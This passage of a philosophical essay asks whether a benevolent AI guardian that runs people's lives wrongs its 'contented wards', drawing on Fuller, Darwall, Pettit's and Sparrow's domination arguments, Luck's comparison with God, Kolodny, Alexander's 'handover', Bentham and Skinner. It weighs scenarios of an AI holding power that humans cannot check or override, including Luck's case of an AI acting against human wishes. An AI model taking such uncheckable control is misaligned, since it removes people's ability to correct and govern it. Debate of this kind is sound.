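The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew a similar distinction between law and what he called managerial direction. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he imagined a king named Rex who keeps failing to make law. Rex decides every case separately, keeps his rules secret, applies them to past actions, and makes them unintelligible, contradictory or impossible to follow. He changes them constantly and ignores them when he judges people. Fuller thought that a ruler who did enough of this would have failed to make law at all, rather than made bad law, because people have to be able to follow law by their own judgement.

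A manager's instructions, like laws, have to be clear, consistent and possible to carry out. But Fuller replied to his critics that a subordinate follows instructions to serve the manager's purposes, whereas citizens follow the law while pursuing their own. A manager may also drop his own instructions when they become inconvenient, while a government that ignores its published rules breaks faith with people who relied on them. Fuller saw a government's every departure from these requirements as an affront to people's dignity as responsible agents.

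A superintelligence might have little use for law in Fuller's sense. Human legislators set one speed limit for everybody partly because they can't work out the best speed for each driver on each bend. An AI that could do this might regard general rules as crude and adjust each car's speed instead. The roads would probably be safer, but drivers would no longer have a rule to understand, apply and hold the AI to.

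Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, connects this to dignity in *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012). Legal systems rely on people to apply norms to themselves. Drivers slow down when they see a speed limit, and builders must work out for themselves what "reasonable care" requires on a particular site. A judge deciding a person's case must hear their side, which no one would do for a dilapidated house, because a person has their own view of the facts and the law.

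Waldron uses "dignity" to mean a high rank that he thinks everyone now holds. He acknowledges that law coerces people, but says it can do so in ways that recognise their ability to understand and argue about what it requires.

Darwall adds that private lawsuits give injured people a standing of their own. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he illustrates this with the cases against O. J. Simpson. The people of California prosecuted Simpson for murder, but Nicole Brown Simpson's estate and Ronald Goldman's parents brought the civil case. An AI guardian might compensate every injured ward immediately, and more accurately than any jury. But the payment would just be more good care if the ward could not have sued the guardian for it or chosen to let the matter drop.

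### Treatment instead of punishment

C. S. Lewis's *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949) argues that giving criminals the punishment they deserve respects them more than trying to cure them, as reformers wanted to do. A deserved sentence comes to an end, and ordinary people can judge whether it is too long, whereas a cure lasts until experts say it is complete. Lewis also thought that curing people against their will, of conditions they might not regard as diseases, puts them on a level with infants and domestic animals. He feared well-meaning tyrants more than greedy ones, because greed is sometimes satisfied, but people who torment others for the victims' own good have a clear conscience and no reason to stop.

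Herbert Morris makes the argument more systematically in *Persons and Punishment* (1968). He compares a society that punishes people for breaking fair rules with one that regards all wrongdoing as a symptom of illness. The therapeutic society sees a person's actions as more like things that happen to her. Doctors can treat her before she has done anything wrong, since it is better to catch an illness early, and the length of treatment does not depend on how serious her offence was. Morris concludes that people have a right to punishment instead of this kind of treatment, and that this right comes from a more basic right to be treated as a person.

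Darwall's theory helps explain this otherwise strange right. If punishment is a way of holding someone responsible, those who punish her must think she could accept the reasons for it. Deterring others or improving her behavior may be good, but neither gives anyone the authority to hold her responsible.

Morris's comparison makes punishment look better than it is. Few actual prisons treat inmates with much respect, and someone facing ten years in one might sensibly prefer a painless cure. But if he is free to refuse the cure and serve his sentence instead, the state has treated him as a person by giving him the choice. That choice might rarely arise under a superintelligence, which could predict most crimes and steer people away from them. This would spare many victims, but the superintelligence would also be treating everyone the way Morris's doctors treat people who have not yet done anything.

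### Do obligations depend on demands?

Darwall presents his theory as a way of making Kant's ethics work, but several Kantians have doubts. Christine Korsgaard likes the idea of a second-personal reason because it explains what it means to owe something *to* someone. But she thinks a person's authority over herself comes first. When I notice I am tempted to do something, I can ask whether I should, and in answering I give myself a law and become accountable to myself. Darwall agrees that nobody can put me under an obligation unless I can put myself under it. Korsgaard therefore asks why we should need other people's demands to discover that we have this ability.

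She also questions whether giving orders commits anyone to equality. If a commander and a soldier both believe that rank alone is a good reason for inferiors to obey, they seem able to give and take orders without supposing that they are equals. Darwall would answer that the commander still has to regard the soldier as able to hold himself to the order. This seems right, but that ability is a fairly minimal kind of equality, and it would not obviously stop the commander from ordering the soldier about for life.

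For wardship, Korsgaard's most serious doubt is that the second-person standpoint looks optional. Darwall offers evidence that people find it very hard to avoid, and mentions that even Stalin felt resentment and the need to justify himself. But a psychological pressure on humans need not affect an AI. If only those who address others are committed to respecting them, a guardian that manages people from the start, without addressing them, might have no such commitment.

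Darwall replies that disrespect cannot destroy anyone's dignity, and that someone who never takes up the second-person standpoint fails to see reasons that exist anyway. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a rational being that made no demands might be a different kind of reasoner rather than a defective one, just as an oak, which cannot move, is a different kind of living thing rather than a defective animal. Darwall does not seem to have a decisive answer. A Kantian could fall back on Korsgaard's view that a ward's standing comes from her ability to give herself laws, whether or not her guardian ever speaks to her. Either way, a guardian that issues even one order or makes one promise can no longer claim that it never addresses anyone.

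Other Kantians, including Oliver Sensen, object that for Kant a demand does not by itself create an obligation. Schaab replies that Darwall never said it did. On Schaab's reading, you can validly demand that a man get off your foot only because he, and anyone else in his place, could make the same demand of himself. This would put Darwall much closer to Kant than his critics suppose.

Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, agrees with Darwall that we can't blame someone unless we think they could have reasoned their way to the right answer. But she doubts that this reasoning has to be second-personal, since a person can apply Kant's test alone. If she is right, Darwall may have explained accountability better than he has explained how people work out what they ought to do. The case against managing people depends mostly on his explanation of accountability.

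Robert Stern criticizes the theory from outside this Kantian dispute. Suppose a passer-by sees one man standing on another's foot and causing him agony. If the passer-by could easily help, he surely ought to. The obvious reason is that someone is suffering, but Darwall does not count suffering as a second-personal reason. Stern presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: suffering does not give anyone a second-personal reason, obligations require second-personal reasons, and other people's suffering can give us obligations.

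Darwall could say that the victim may resent a passer-by who walks on, and so has the authority to demand help. Stern thinks this gets the order wrong. If the passer-by would be wronging the victim, that alone may oblige him to help, and any right to demand help would follow from it. Stern gives the example of a sick dog, whose owner ought to take it to the vet although the dog can't demand anything. Darwall has to say that the moral community makes the demand for the dog, as Dr Seuss's Lorax speaks for the trees. But this community is an ideal, and Stern wonders whether an imaginary demand can bind anyone.

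Darwall can also ask what makes an obligation binding if no one has the authority to insist on it. Stern borrows an answer from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that some reasons exclude others from consideration. On this view, the victim's pain might exclude the passer-by's wish to get home early. Darwall could object that this is mysterious, but his own appeal to an ideal community is hardly less mysterious.

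If Stern is right, the theory does not explain all obligation, and a ward who never demands anything could still be wronged. That helps the case against guardianship, but a guardian could also fulfil all its obligations to its wards without having to answer to anyone. Opponents of wardship would then have to show separately that people are owed answers from whoever runs their lives. The daughter with the broccoli is some evidence that they are, because her complaint seems fair even if her parents are right about what is good for her.

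### What the contented ward lacks

Suppose the contented ward's guardian manages her perfectly. If it disappoints her, it notices and puts things right, but it does not apologise, because an apology would acknowledge that she had a claim to something better. She cannot release it from an obligation to her, since it recognises none. Darwall, following the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, defines a favour as better treatment than one person owes another. If the guardian owes her nothing that she could claim, she can't tell its favours from what she is owed.

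The guardian also expects nothing of her. When she breaks a promise, the guardian makes sure nobody suffers for it and perhaps arranges her week so she is less likely to do it again. She might find this restful, but the guardian does not blame her, because it regards what she did as a fault in the arrangements.

She can quarrel with her sister, make promises to her friends and forgive them when they let her down, so she isn't isolated in the way Strawson feared. But she has no such relationship with the one party whose decisions shape everything else, including how much her own promises can achieve.

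On Darwall's view, a guardian may still have an obligation to a ward who doesn't mind the arrangement, because an obligation can exist even if nobody demands that it be met. People can waive their claims, as a lender can forgive a debt, and a ward who knows about the arrangement and doesn't object may be doing something similar. But waiving a claim is itself a use of authority, so her guardian would have to recognise that she had the claim. A ward who doesn't know she has a guardian hasn't waived anything. If the guardian altered her so that she would not mind, her silence is a result of that alteration.

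Another guardian might explain its decisions to her, listen to her objections, change course when she was right, and apologise. If an AI can really do these things, it would be addressing her, and most of this complaint would disappear. She still could not dismiss it, and it could stop listening whenever it chose.

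## Living under a power that one cannot check

A guardian that listens to its wards' objections can still decide to stop listening. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think this alone makes the wards unfree. A Roman slave whose master let him do whatever he liked was still a slave, because he acted by permission. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this condition domination, after the Latin *dominatio*, the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. People are dominated when another has a power to interfere with them that they cannot control, even if the other never uses it.

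### What domination is

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to revive this idea. In his view, you interfere with someone's choice if you remove one of her options, attach a penalty to it, mislead her about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these things. Suppose an employer can fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but at election time lets everyone say what they like. The worker speaks her mind, but only because her employer is willing to let her.

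Sparrow works from the definition Pettit gave in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it has the capacity to interfere,
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
3. the interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Pettit calls an act arbitrary if the agent can do it or not, as it pleases, and nothing forces the agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. An arbitrary act need not be capricious or unjust. A guardian might follow its wards' interests perfectly, but if it does so only because it wants to, its acts are still arbitrary.

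Interference is compatible with freedom if the people subject to it control it. Governments tax and regulate people, and Pettit thinks citizens can still be free if they deny the state three kinds of power. A constitutional right to leave can keep it from trapping them, independent courts that apply the same law to everyone can keep it from singling out individuals for special treatment, and elections and protest can keep it from imposing whatever laws it likes regardless of their views. If these safeguards work, a woman who finds a prison going up behind her house has good reason to think it was tough luck and not the result of officials' ill will.

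A contented ward, like Pettit's citizen, could be sure that nobody bore her any ill will, but her only basis for this would be her guardian's character. The citizen shares control of a system that would have produced the same decision without any hostility towards her.

Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of what the other could do to them. The test concerns reasons more than feelings, since a timid man may fear a harmless neighbour and a slave may be too brave to fear anyone.

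### Why Sparrow thinks kindness is not enough

Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly superintelligence might avoid dominating people. One is to interfere only when this is in their interests. Sparrow replies that the superintelligence would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. People who can do as they wish only while a stronger party allows it would lose that freedom as soon as that party changed its mind.

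The AI might instead ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and carry out their decisions, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, because people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he thinks power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that a government must justify itself in terms citizens accept, and that if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could give excellent reasons, but people it failed to convince could not stop it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that existing checks on unelected officials depend on people capable enough to monitor and override them.

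The guardian's makers could divide it into several AIs that check one another, much as Pettit would separate judges from ministers. But in Pettit's republic the people uphold the separation, and wards would have no way to uphold it.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to want to act against people's interests, which he admits pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that such a machine could still "eat" us if it wanted to, so we would still be subject to its whims. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would really be an agent. Locking in its motives would also lock in any mistake about what people's interests are.

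Sparrow may be conceding too much here. An AI that could not act against people's interests might still have to choose between futures that would all be good for them, such as spreading across the galaxy or staying on Earth. If people disagreed with its choice and could not change it, its power would still be arbitrary on Pettit's definition, which refers to people's interests as they themselves judge them.

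The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to the idea that an unused power can make people unfree. Any group of people could band together against you, so if the possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is dominated and no institution can end it. Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses the possibility that a group will gain power over you with power it already has. Your neighbours might one day form a gang, and you should worry about that in proportion to how likely it is. If a gang already controls your street, you can also complain about the power it has, however unlikely it is to use it. By this standard, people today only risk being dominated by a superintelligence, while people living under an AI guardian would already be unfree.

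This saves the theory from absurdity, but someone who cares only about what is likely to happen will still ask why an unused power matters. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives one reason. A slave will probably do what suits his master because he expects the master to step in if he doesn't, so the master controls him without intervening. A ward may likewise plan her life around what her guardian will allow. But if she would have wanted the same life anyway, the republican has to say that the guardian's power is objectionable in itself.

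Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should give up their freedom and become an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". He still thinks people should regard the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. Someone who accepted slavery to avoid being killed would be making a sensible choice, but that would not make slavery acceptable.

### Luck's comparison with God

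Morgan Luck, a philosopher in Australia, thinks this argument proves too much. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks it into steps, roughly these:

1. Freedom is something people should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to have no dominator.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate people.
4. So people should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

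Luck says that if the argument works, it also works with "God" in place of "a friendly superintelligence". Luck borrows a fairly minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Sparrow's points then apply to God too. God would interfere only for the best, but so would the benevolent dictator. God might consult people, but they could not depose God if they disagreed, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

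The comparison also weakens Sparrow's doubt about whether an AI with built-in limits would be an agent. A perfectly good God cannot want anything immoral, but people don't usually conclude from this that God is not an agent. Luck adds that you are still an agent even though you presumably can't want to torture a child for fun.

Anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not, therefore has to reject one of the premises. Luck suggests rejecting the first, at least as a demand for complete freedom, and describes two futures to show why. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself and sinks into decadence despite the AI's efforts. To protect its luxuries, humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, a superintelligence.

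In one of these futures, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free rather than as free as possible. The right kind of ruler would leave them as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to interfere when it should. It would treat the loss of freedom as a harm. It might let a parent scold a child a little too harshly, but it would stop the parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

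Luck also uses parenthood as an example of acceptable domination. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues from within republicanism that parents dominate their children, because they have enormous power over them and need to meet only low standards to get and keep it. She thinks eliminating this domination would involve an unacceptable loss. As Luck explains her view, children would lose adequate care and intimacy, so they should be as free as possible while their parents keep this power. Luck infers that we should object only to being *wrongly* dominated.

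### How far the reply succeeds

Luck admits that children's mental capabilities make them vulnerable in ways that may justify dominating them for their own good, and that this does not apply to adults. Luck uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, which already follows from Sparrow's concession about pets. Someone could argue that humans are like children compared with a superintelligence, and so not mature enough to govern themselves, but Luck does not make that argument.

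Gheaus's reasoning may count against permanent guardianship. She accepts parents' power because children need care and closeness that they could not get without it. Adults can get care from doctors they are free to leave, and closeness from friends who don't rule them. A guardian limited to the power that adults' care requires would probably have to give up most of its power over them.

The two futures don't justify much guardianship either. The AI in the better future protects aliens from humans, and most people already agree that one may stop a mass murderer without his consent. The contented ward's guardian also decides matters that threaten nobody, such as which of several good futures humanity should have. Even a republican could prefer the AI that steps in, because aliens can suffer domination too. The example also leaves out the option of a power that can prevent atrocities and still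 be checked, as human police are by courts and voters.

A republican could accept that God's existence would be bad for human freedom, or instead point out that Luck's God might never intervene, whereas an AI guardian decides its wards' affairs every day. Unlike God's existence, building a superintelligence is a human choice, and those who build a master for everyone else owe them a justification. In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reject the idea of being "rightly dominated" by an AI, which they find highly problematic if people understand how the AI works and even more so if they don't.

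Luck's best point is that a loss of freedom can be worth accepting. Luck and Sparrow agree that wards would be less free, but disagree about whether the loss is worth it. But Luck's optimal freedom depends on a ruler that *would* interfere only when it was right to do so. This condition describes the ruler's motives and doesn't limit its power, so its wards would still have only the freedom it permitted. Luck is also not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be such a ruler.

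### Standing as another's inferior

Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what is bad about having a master. He thinks a slave's basic complaint is that he stands beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Reviewing Kolodny's 2023 book *The Pecking Order* under the same title, Wilson (2024) explains that such hierarchies consist of inequalities in power, authority or regard, which includes respect and courtesy. Many of these inequalities are harmless. A flight attendant can tell passengers what to do, but only about a few things and only until they land. Inequalities are objectionable when nothing limits them in this way, for example when they are permanent, wide-ranging and impossible to escape. A permanent AI guardian's power over its wards would be all three.

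A contented ward of an AI guardian might not be its inferior. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny says that only individual, natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another, which excludes institutions and forces of nature. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether you are the equal of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter & Gamble. If the state seems to be above you, your superiors are really the people who make its decisions. Likewise, if a company's directors controlled the AI guardian, its wards would be inferior to the directors. But if nobody controlled it, all humans might be equals while subject to its power, as they are while subject to the weather.

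Kolodny also requires a genuine relationship. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, takes this to mean that the parties either interact or belong to a common society. She discusses a gentle giant who has gone to live on a hill near a community. He could interfere with the community whenever he liked but has no wish to. Republicans generally say that he dominates the community, but Kolodny denies that its members are his inferiors.

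A superintelligence might belong to no human society, but unlike the giant, it would deal with its wards constantly. A foreign governor can be the superior of people whose society he never joins, because he gives them orders. Wards could likewise be an AI's inferiors without sharing a society with it, and only Kolodny's restriction of inferiority to relations between natural persons rules this out.

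The restriction makes sense for Indonesia, because nobody can converse with a country. It is less convincing for a machine that talks to people, gives them orders and receives their thanks. People have placed themselves below gods for thousands of years, and this does not seem to be a category mistake. Kolodny thinks concern about inferiority comes from the pecking orders of social animals, so he could reply that it does not extend to an AI, which is outside the group. Perhaps people who object to having an AI as a master are misapplying an instinct about other humans. But their objection could still be justified, even if the instinct behind it began among rivals.

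Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about invasion and social hierarchy. An AI guardian need not invade a contented ward's body or property. If it cannot outrank her either, the republican objection may seem powerful only because it reminds people of human masters. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable even without inferiority, but he finds inferiority more clearly objectionable.

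Pettit replies that people in servitude would surely complain more about their master's power than about their rank. He also quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who says the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". So much is wrong with slavery that it is hard to tell from it which complaint is basic. The contented ward is a better test, because she is under another's power and might not be anyone's inferior. But people's intuitions about her are less reliable, since nobody has met such a ward.

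### Whether anyone has to feel it

Domination does not depend on how anyone feels about it. In Pettit's view, if someone had the power to interfere in your basic choices, you were unfree at the time, even if you only discovered it years later. A ward who does not know she has a guardian is therefore as unfree as one who knows and does not mind. Whoever holds the power must be aware of it, as a superintelligence running people's affairs would be.

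On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, inferiority requires the weaker party either to submit or to notice that the stronger party exercises its power or welcomes having it. Fear counts as submission, and so does gratitude to the stronger party for not using its power. The ward who doesn't know about her guardian would then not be its inferior. The ward who knows but doesn't mind would be, if a machine can be anyone's superior, because she can see it exercising its power.

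Pettit illustrates the difference between inferiority and domination with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says that if the problem is inferiority, Torvald could solve it by feeling only goodwill towards her, and perhaps even regretting his power, but if the problem is domination, the law has to change.

The eyeball test is harder to apply to the contented ward than Sparrow suggests. He uses it to find out whether people feel dominated, assuming that they usually judge their relationships accurately. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes a similar republican picture, in which slaves with kind masters live in permanent uncertainty, ingratiate themselves and lower their ambitions. The contented ward need not do any of this,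 because she is at ease and her guardian has no use for flattery. Pettit's version of the test asks whether she has good reason for fear or deference. If her guardian is certain to remain kind, it is hard to say what she has to fear, but she has reason to defer because the guardian can block anything she plans.

On Pettit's view, the ward lacks freedom. She also lacks dignity in the sense of rank, because republicans regard freedom as a status that lets people meet as equals. She keeps her dignity in the sense of worth, and may live in a very dignified way. Kolodny objects directly to her lack of rank, and is concerned with freedom only in the sense of having no master. He defines this as the absence of certain relationships between people, so a hermit has it automatically. If he is right that only natural persons can be superiors, a ward with no human above her would also be free in this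 sense, even if a machine could overrule any of her decisions.

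## The case that contented wards are not wronged

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) treats government as a service provider, so people may let a better provider take over, whereas in republican political theory a ruler whom nobody can remove is a master, however kind. On Alexander's view, anyone who objects to an AI guardian has to find fault with its service, so a ward who is content with the service has no grounds for complaint.

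### A better provider

Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if it tramples on human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes it.

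One of the five visions of handover that Parekh uses to illustrate his post is "God", which is also Alexander's fifth version. Under it, people would be the AI's wards if they could not take back control. Teslo, who reads Alexander as favouring this version, doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent, but the test case assumes that someone has.

The comparison seems to fail on the point republicans care about most, because customers can usually leave a bad provider and wards cannot. Alexander's side can reply that being able to leave matters only as protection against bad treatment. People want to be able to change electricity companies because theirs might raise its prices or cut them off. If they knew it would always be the cheapest and most reliable, the right to switch would be of almost no use to them.

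This argument relies on a theory of government that the philosopher Richard Arneson has defended. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argues that democracy is justified only by its results. A vote gives a person a small amount of power over others, and Arneson thinks nobody is entitled to such power apart from the good it does. He expects democracy to produce the best results in modern societies, but rule by a superintelligence could produce better ones.

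Each voter's share of power is also tiny. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If a contented ward gives up only this, she loses less control over her life than she would by moving in with a strict flatmate. People who think she is wronged will say that citizens control a government together, even though none of them could do so alone. That seems right, and a handover would end this joint control, though someone who always votes for the losing side might not miss it.

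People who build AI often picture a good future as something like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation of plenty and humans live well in their care. Parekh notes that Elon Musk admires the Culture and that Dario Amodei once named it as the closest picture of a good future. But Banks's humans can leave the Culture, and they vote on whether it goes to war, so they have more control than the contented ward.

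Some delegation to AI is already ordinary. Responding to the Axios report about Anthropic, Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI was already making decisions in his own coding session. He also quoted roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who thinks that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology, whatever they intend. Roon may be right, but this better explains how people could become wards than why they would not be wronged.

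### Bentham's happy machines

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, considered a similar objection in his 1787 letters on the Panopticon, a circular building in which an inspector at the centre could watch every inmate without being seen. He proposed it for prisons, factories, hospitals and schools. In the letter on schools, he asks whether so much discipline would produce machines that merely looked like people. He answers that what matters is whether the pupils would be happier: "call them machines: so they were but happy ones, I should not care." He adds that wars and storms are best to read about, but peace and calm are better to enjoy.

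Bentham says that whatever the pupils lost would not matter in itself if they were happy, and he could say the same of the contented ward.

But Bentham did not trust the inspector. He wanted any member of the public to be able to look inside the building, and in his later constitutional writings he wanted voters to be able to dismiss officials. His main reason was that people with power tend to use it for their own benefit. That reason would not apply to a guardian that was certain to remain benevolent, and under Bentham's theory the ward would have few other grounds for objecting.

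### Skinner on control

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that the idea of dignity did harm. He argues in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that genes and environment determine all behaviour, and he focuses on the consequences that similar behaviour has had before. If screaming gets a child attention, she will scream more. If her parents refuse to control her, playmates, advertisers and accidents will shape her instead. Skinner therefore sees the choice as one between well-designed control and control that nobody has thought about.

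Skinner uses "dignity" to mean the credit people get for what they do, which is narrower than worth or rank. He observes that we give more credit when we cannot see why someone behaved well. For example, we admire a secret donor more than one who gets a tax deduction. He argues that a well-designed society would make good behaviour easy and leave less to admire, so people who prize dignity resist the design. He quotes the biologist T. H. Huxley, who said he would gladly be wound up like a clock every morning if that made him always think what is true and do what is right.

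Skinner might say that something already controlled the people diving off the harbour wall before the AI arrived, perhaps their friends' cheers. On this view, the AI has only replaced those influences with ones that don't lead to broken necks.

But even if all behaviour has causes, some causes work through a person's judgement, as a warning about shallow water does, and others bypass it, as a drug does. In his lecture, Strawson denied that determinism would give anyone a reason to abandon the participant attitude. Noam Chomsky, who reviewed Skinner's book in 1971, found little science in it. He also objected that under Skinner's theory, a smoothly run concentration camp whose inmates had learned to cause no trouble could count as almost perfect.

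Skinner therefore needs some other way to tell good control from bad. He suggested, among other things, that controllers should belong to the group they control, so that they have to live with the results. A superintelligence would not obviously meet this condition, though it could perhaps have the wards' welfare as its goal.

### How lives go for the people who live them

Welfarism is the view that only how well lives go for those who live them fundamentally matters morally. Bentham's utilitarianism is one form of it, and L. W. Sumner defends the general view in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). Welfarists disagree about what makes a life go well, so they also disagree about what the contented ward has lost.

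Hedonists, who think a good life is a pleasant one, will say that a contented ward has lost nothing. Many of them accept the experience requirement, the thesis that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience.

On another theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Zhou, who did not want a handover, would then be worse off under a guardian even if it made him comfortable. His daughter might not be worse off if she grew up without wanting a say.

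Other welfarists think some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and self-rule could be one of these. The contented ward would then have lost something important. But friendship, knowledge and health would presumably also be among these goods, and a good enough guardian might give her so much more of them that her life went better overall.

Welfarists also have to explain why the surgeon who removed her patient's mole against his wishes seems to have wronged him. They can say that surgeons make mistakes and patients fear them, so lives go better if surgeons always ask first. On this view, a surgeon who breaks the rule deserves blame even if she happens to save someone. John Stuart Mill defended liberty partly on similar grounds in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong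 place.

A guardian that rarely made mistakes and that nobody feared would greatly weaken this case for the rule. A welfarist could then say that the guardian does not wrong its ward, even though the surgeon wronged her patient. Kantians will think this reasoning gets the surgeon's case wrong too, because the patient's complaint is that the mole was his and so the decision about it was his to make.

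Mill also argued, however, that people develop their abilities only by making choices. If he was right, wards might have worse lives than they realised. A welfarist guardian would have to take this into account, and might leave people many choices, including some they would make badly. But it would do so because choosing was good for them, which is the wrong reason on Darwall's view.

### Whether "dignity" adds anything

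The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argues in her 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Dignity Is a Useless Concept*, that in medical ethics the word "dignity" either restates a more precise idea or is a mere slogan. People who demand death with dignity usually want doctors to follow a dying patient's wishes, which is respect for autonomy. Some people say medical students violate dignity by practising procedures on the newly dead. Macklin replies that a corpse has no autonomy to respect, though its relatives may have feelings to consider. She concludes that the concept "can be eliminated without any loss of content."

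The psychologist Steven Pinker took up her argument in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), a response to a collection of essays from the US President's Council on Bioethics. He says that what counts as dignified varies with time and place, and that people readily trade dignity for other things, as they do when they have a colonoscopy. He also thinks dignity can be harmful, because despots and religious authorities invoke it to suppress what offends them. But he grants that it has some use, since people are more inclined to respect those who look dignified, and stripping prisoners of their dignity makes it easier to abuse them.

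Pinker's colonoscopy example shows only that people will temporarily give up a dignified way of living. The patient keeps his worth and can still sue the hospital. Kantians and republicans object to the loss of something other than a dignified way of living, so the example does not answer them. Macklin's charge that "dignity" is vague is more serious, because people do shift between senses of the word, but the usual remedy is to say which sense one means. "Autonomy" is hardly clearer, since Kant uses it to mean giving oneself moral law and doctors use it to mean, roughly, that a patient may refuse treatment.

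Suzy Killmister replies to Macklin in *Dignity: not such a useless concept* (2010). She ties dignity to a person's capacity to live by her own standards, and others can frustrate that capacity by humiliating her. A patient who chose her own operation could still complain that the staff violated her dignity if they then left her half-dressed in a corridor.

Dignity and autonomy can also conflict, which suggests they are different things. In the 1990s a French mayor banned a show in which Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, let customers throw him onto a mattress. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in the name of human dignity. Wackenheim, who wanted the work, told the UN Human Rights Committee that dignity consisted in having a job, but he lost there too in 2002. Pinker's side can fairly point out that Wackenheim lost his living because of other people's idea of dignity.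 An AI guardian might overrule its wards on the same grounds, so someone who fears guardianship should be careful about which sense of dignity to defend.

Macklin and Pinker offer little help to a defender of wardship, because neither rejects dignity in favour of happiness, as Bentham might. Macklin wants doctors to respect persons, which for her includes obtaining their voluntary, informed consent. Pinker bases autonomy on every human's capacity to suffer, prosper, reason and choose, and concludes that no human has the right to impinge on another's life, body or freedom. He was not writing about AI, but it would be strange for a machine to have this right when no human does.

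In medicine, not minding is different from consenting. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient just because she is sure he would be pleased with the result. By this standard, the ward who knows she has a guardian and does not mind has not consented, and the ward who does not know could not have consented. We can object to both cases on grounds of autonomy, without appealing to dignity.

A guardian could try to satisfy Macklin by asking each person's permission before doing anything to them. This could work for operations, jobs and perhaps marriages, but not for the direction of civilisation, which affects everyone and which some people will always refuse to accept. Human governments also act without unanimous consent, so autonomy as doctors understand it cannot settle who should govern. Macklin and Pinker would need to say more about politics than they do, and republican theory could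 supply what is missing.

### Twenty-five million lives a year

About 62 million people die each year, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Suppose a permanent AI guardian would postpone 40 per cent of these deaths, or roughly 25 million a year, by curing diseases and stopping wars and accidents. Suppose also that each person it saves would live another 20 years in good health. The 40 per cent and the 20 years are invented, but they make it easier to see what different moral theories imply.

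An absolutist, who thinks some wrongs are impermissible whatever the consequences, must say that nobody may set up the guardian. Kant took this view of justice, writing that if it perishes, there is no longer any value in people's living on the earth. Absolutists can add that cancer and war would kill the 25 million, and that refusing a guardian is not killing anyone. But one of the dying might gladly have accepted a guardian in exchange for his life, and the absolutist would have to tell him that she is refusing the guardian out of respect for persons, including him.

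Threshold deontologists think it is wrong to violate people's rights unless enough is at stake. They disagree about how much is enough, and critics object that any figure is arbitrary. If the threshold is simply a total, 25 million lives a year would exceed almost any threshold proposed.

The answer may be different if the threshold depends on how many people are wronged. Philosophers usually discuss cases in which someone wrongs one person to save many, but a guardian would make wards of all 8.3 billion people alive. About 130 million more wards would be born each year, roughly five for every life the guardian saved. A rule that required even one life saved for each person wronged would therefore forbid the guardianship. Making someone a comfortable ward is a much milder wrong than torturing her, so perhaps a lower ratio would be enough. It also matters that the wards are the people being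 saved. In an average year, each has about a 1 in 330 chance of having her life saved.

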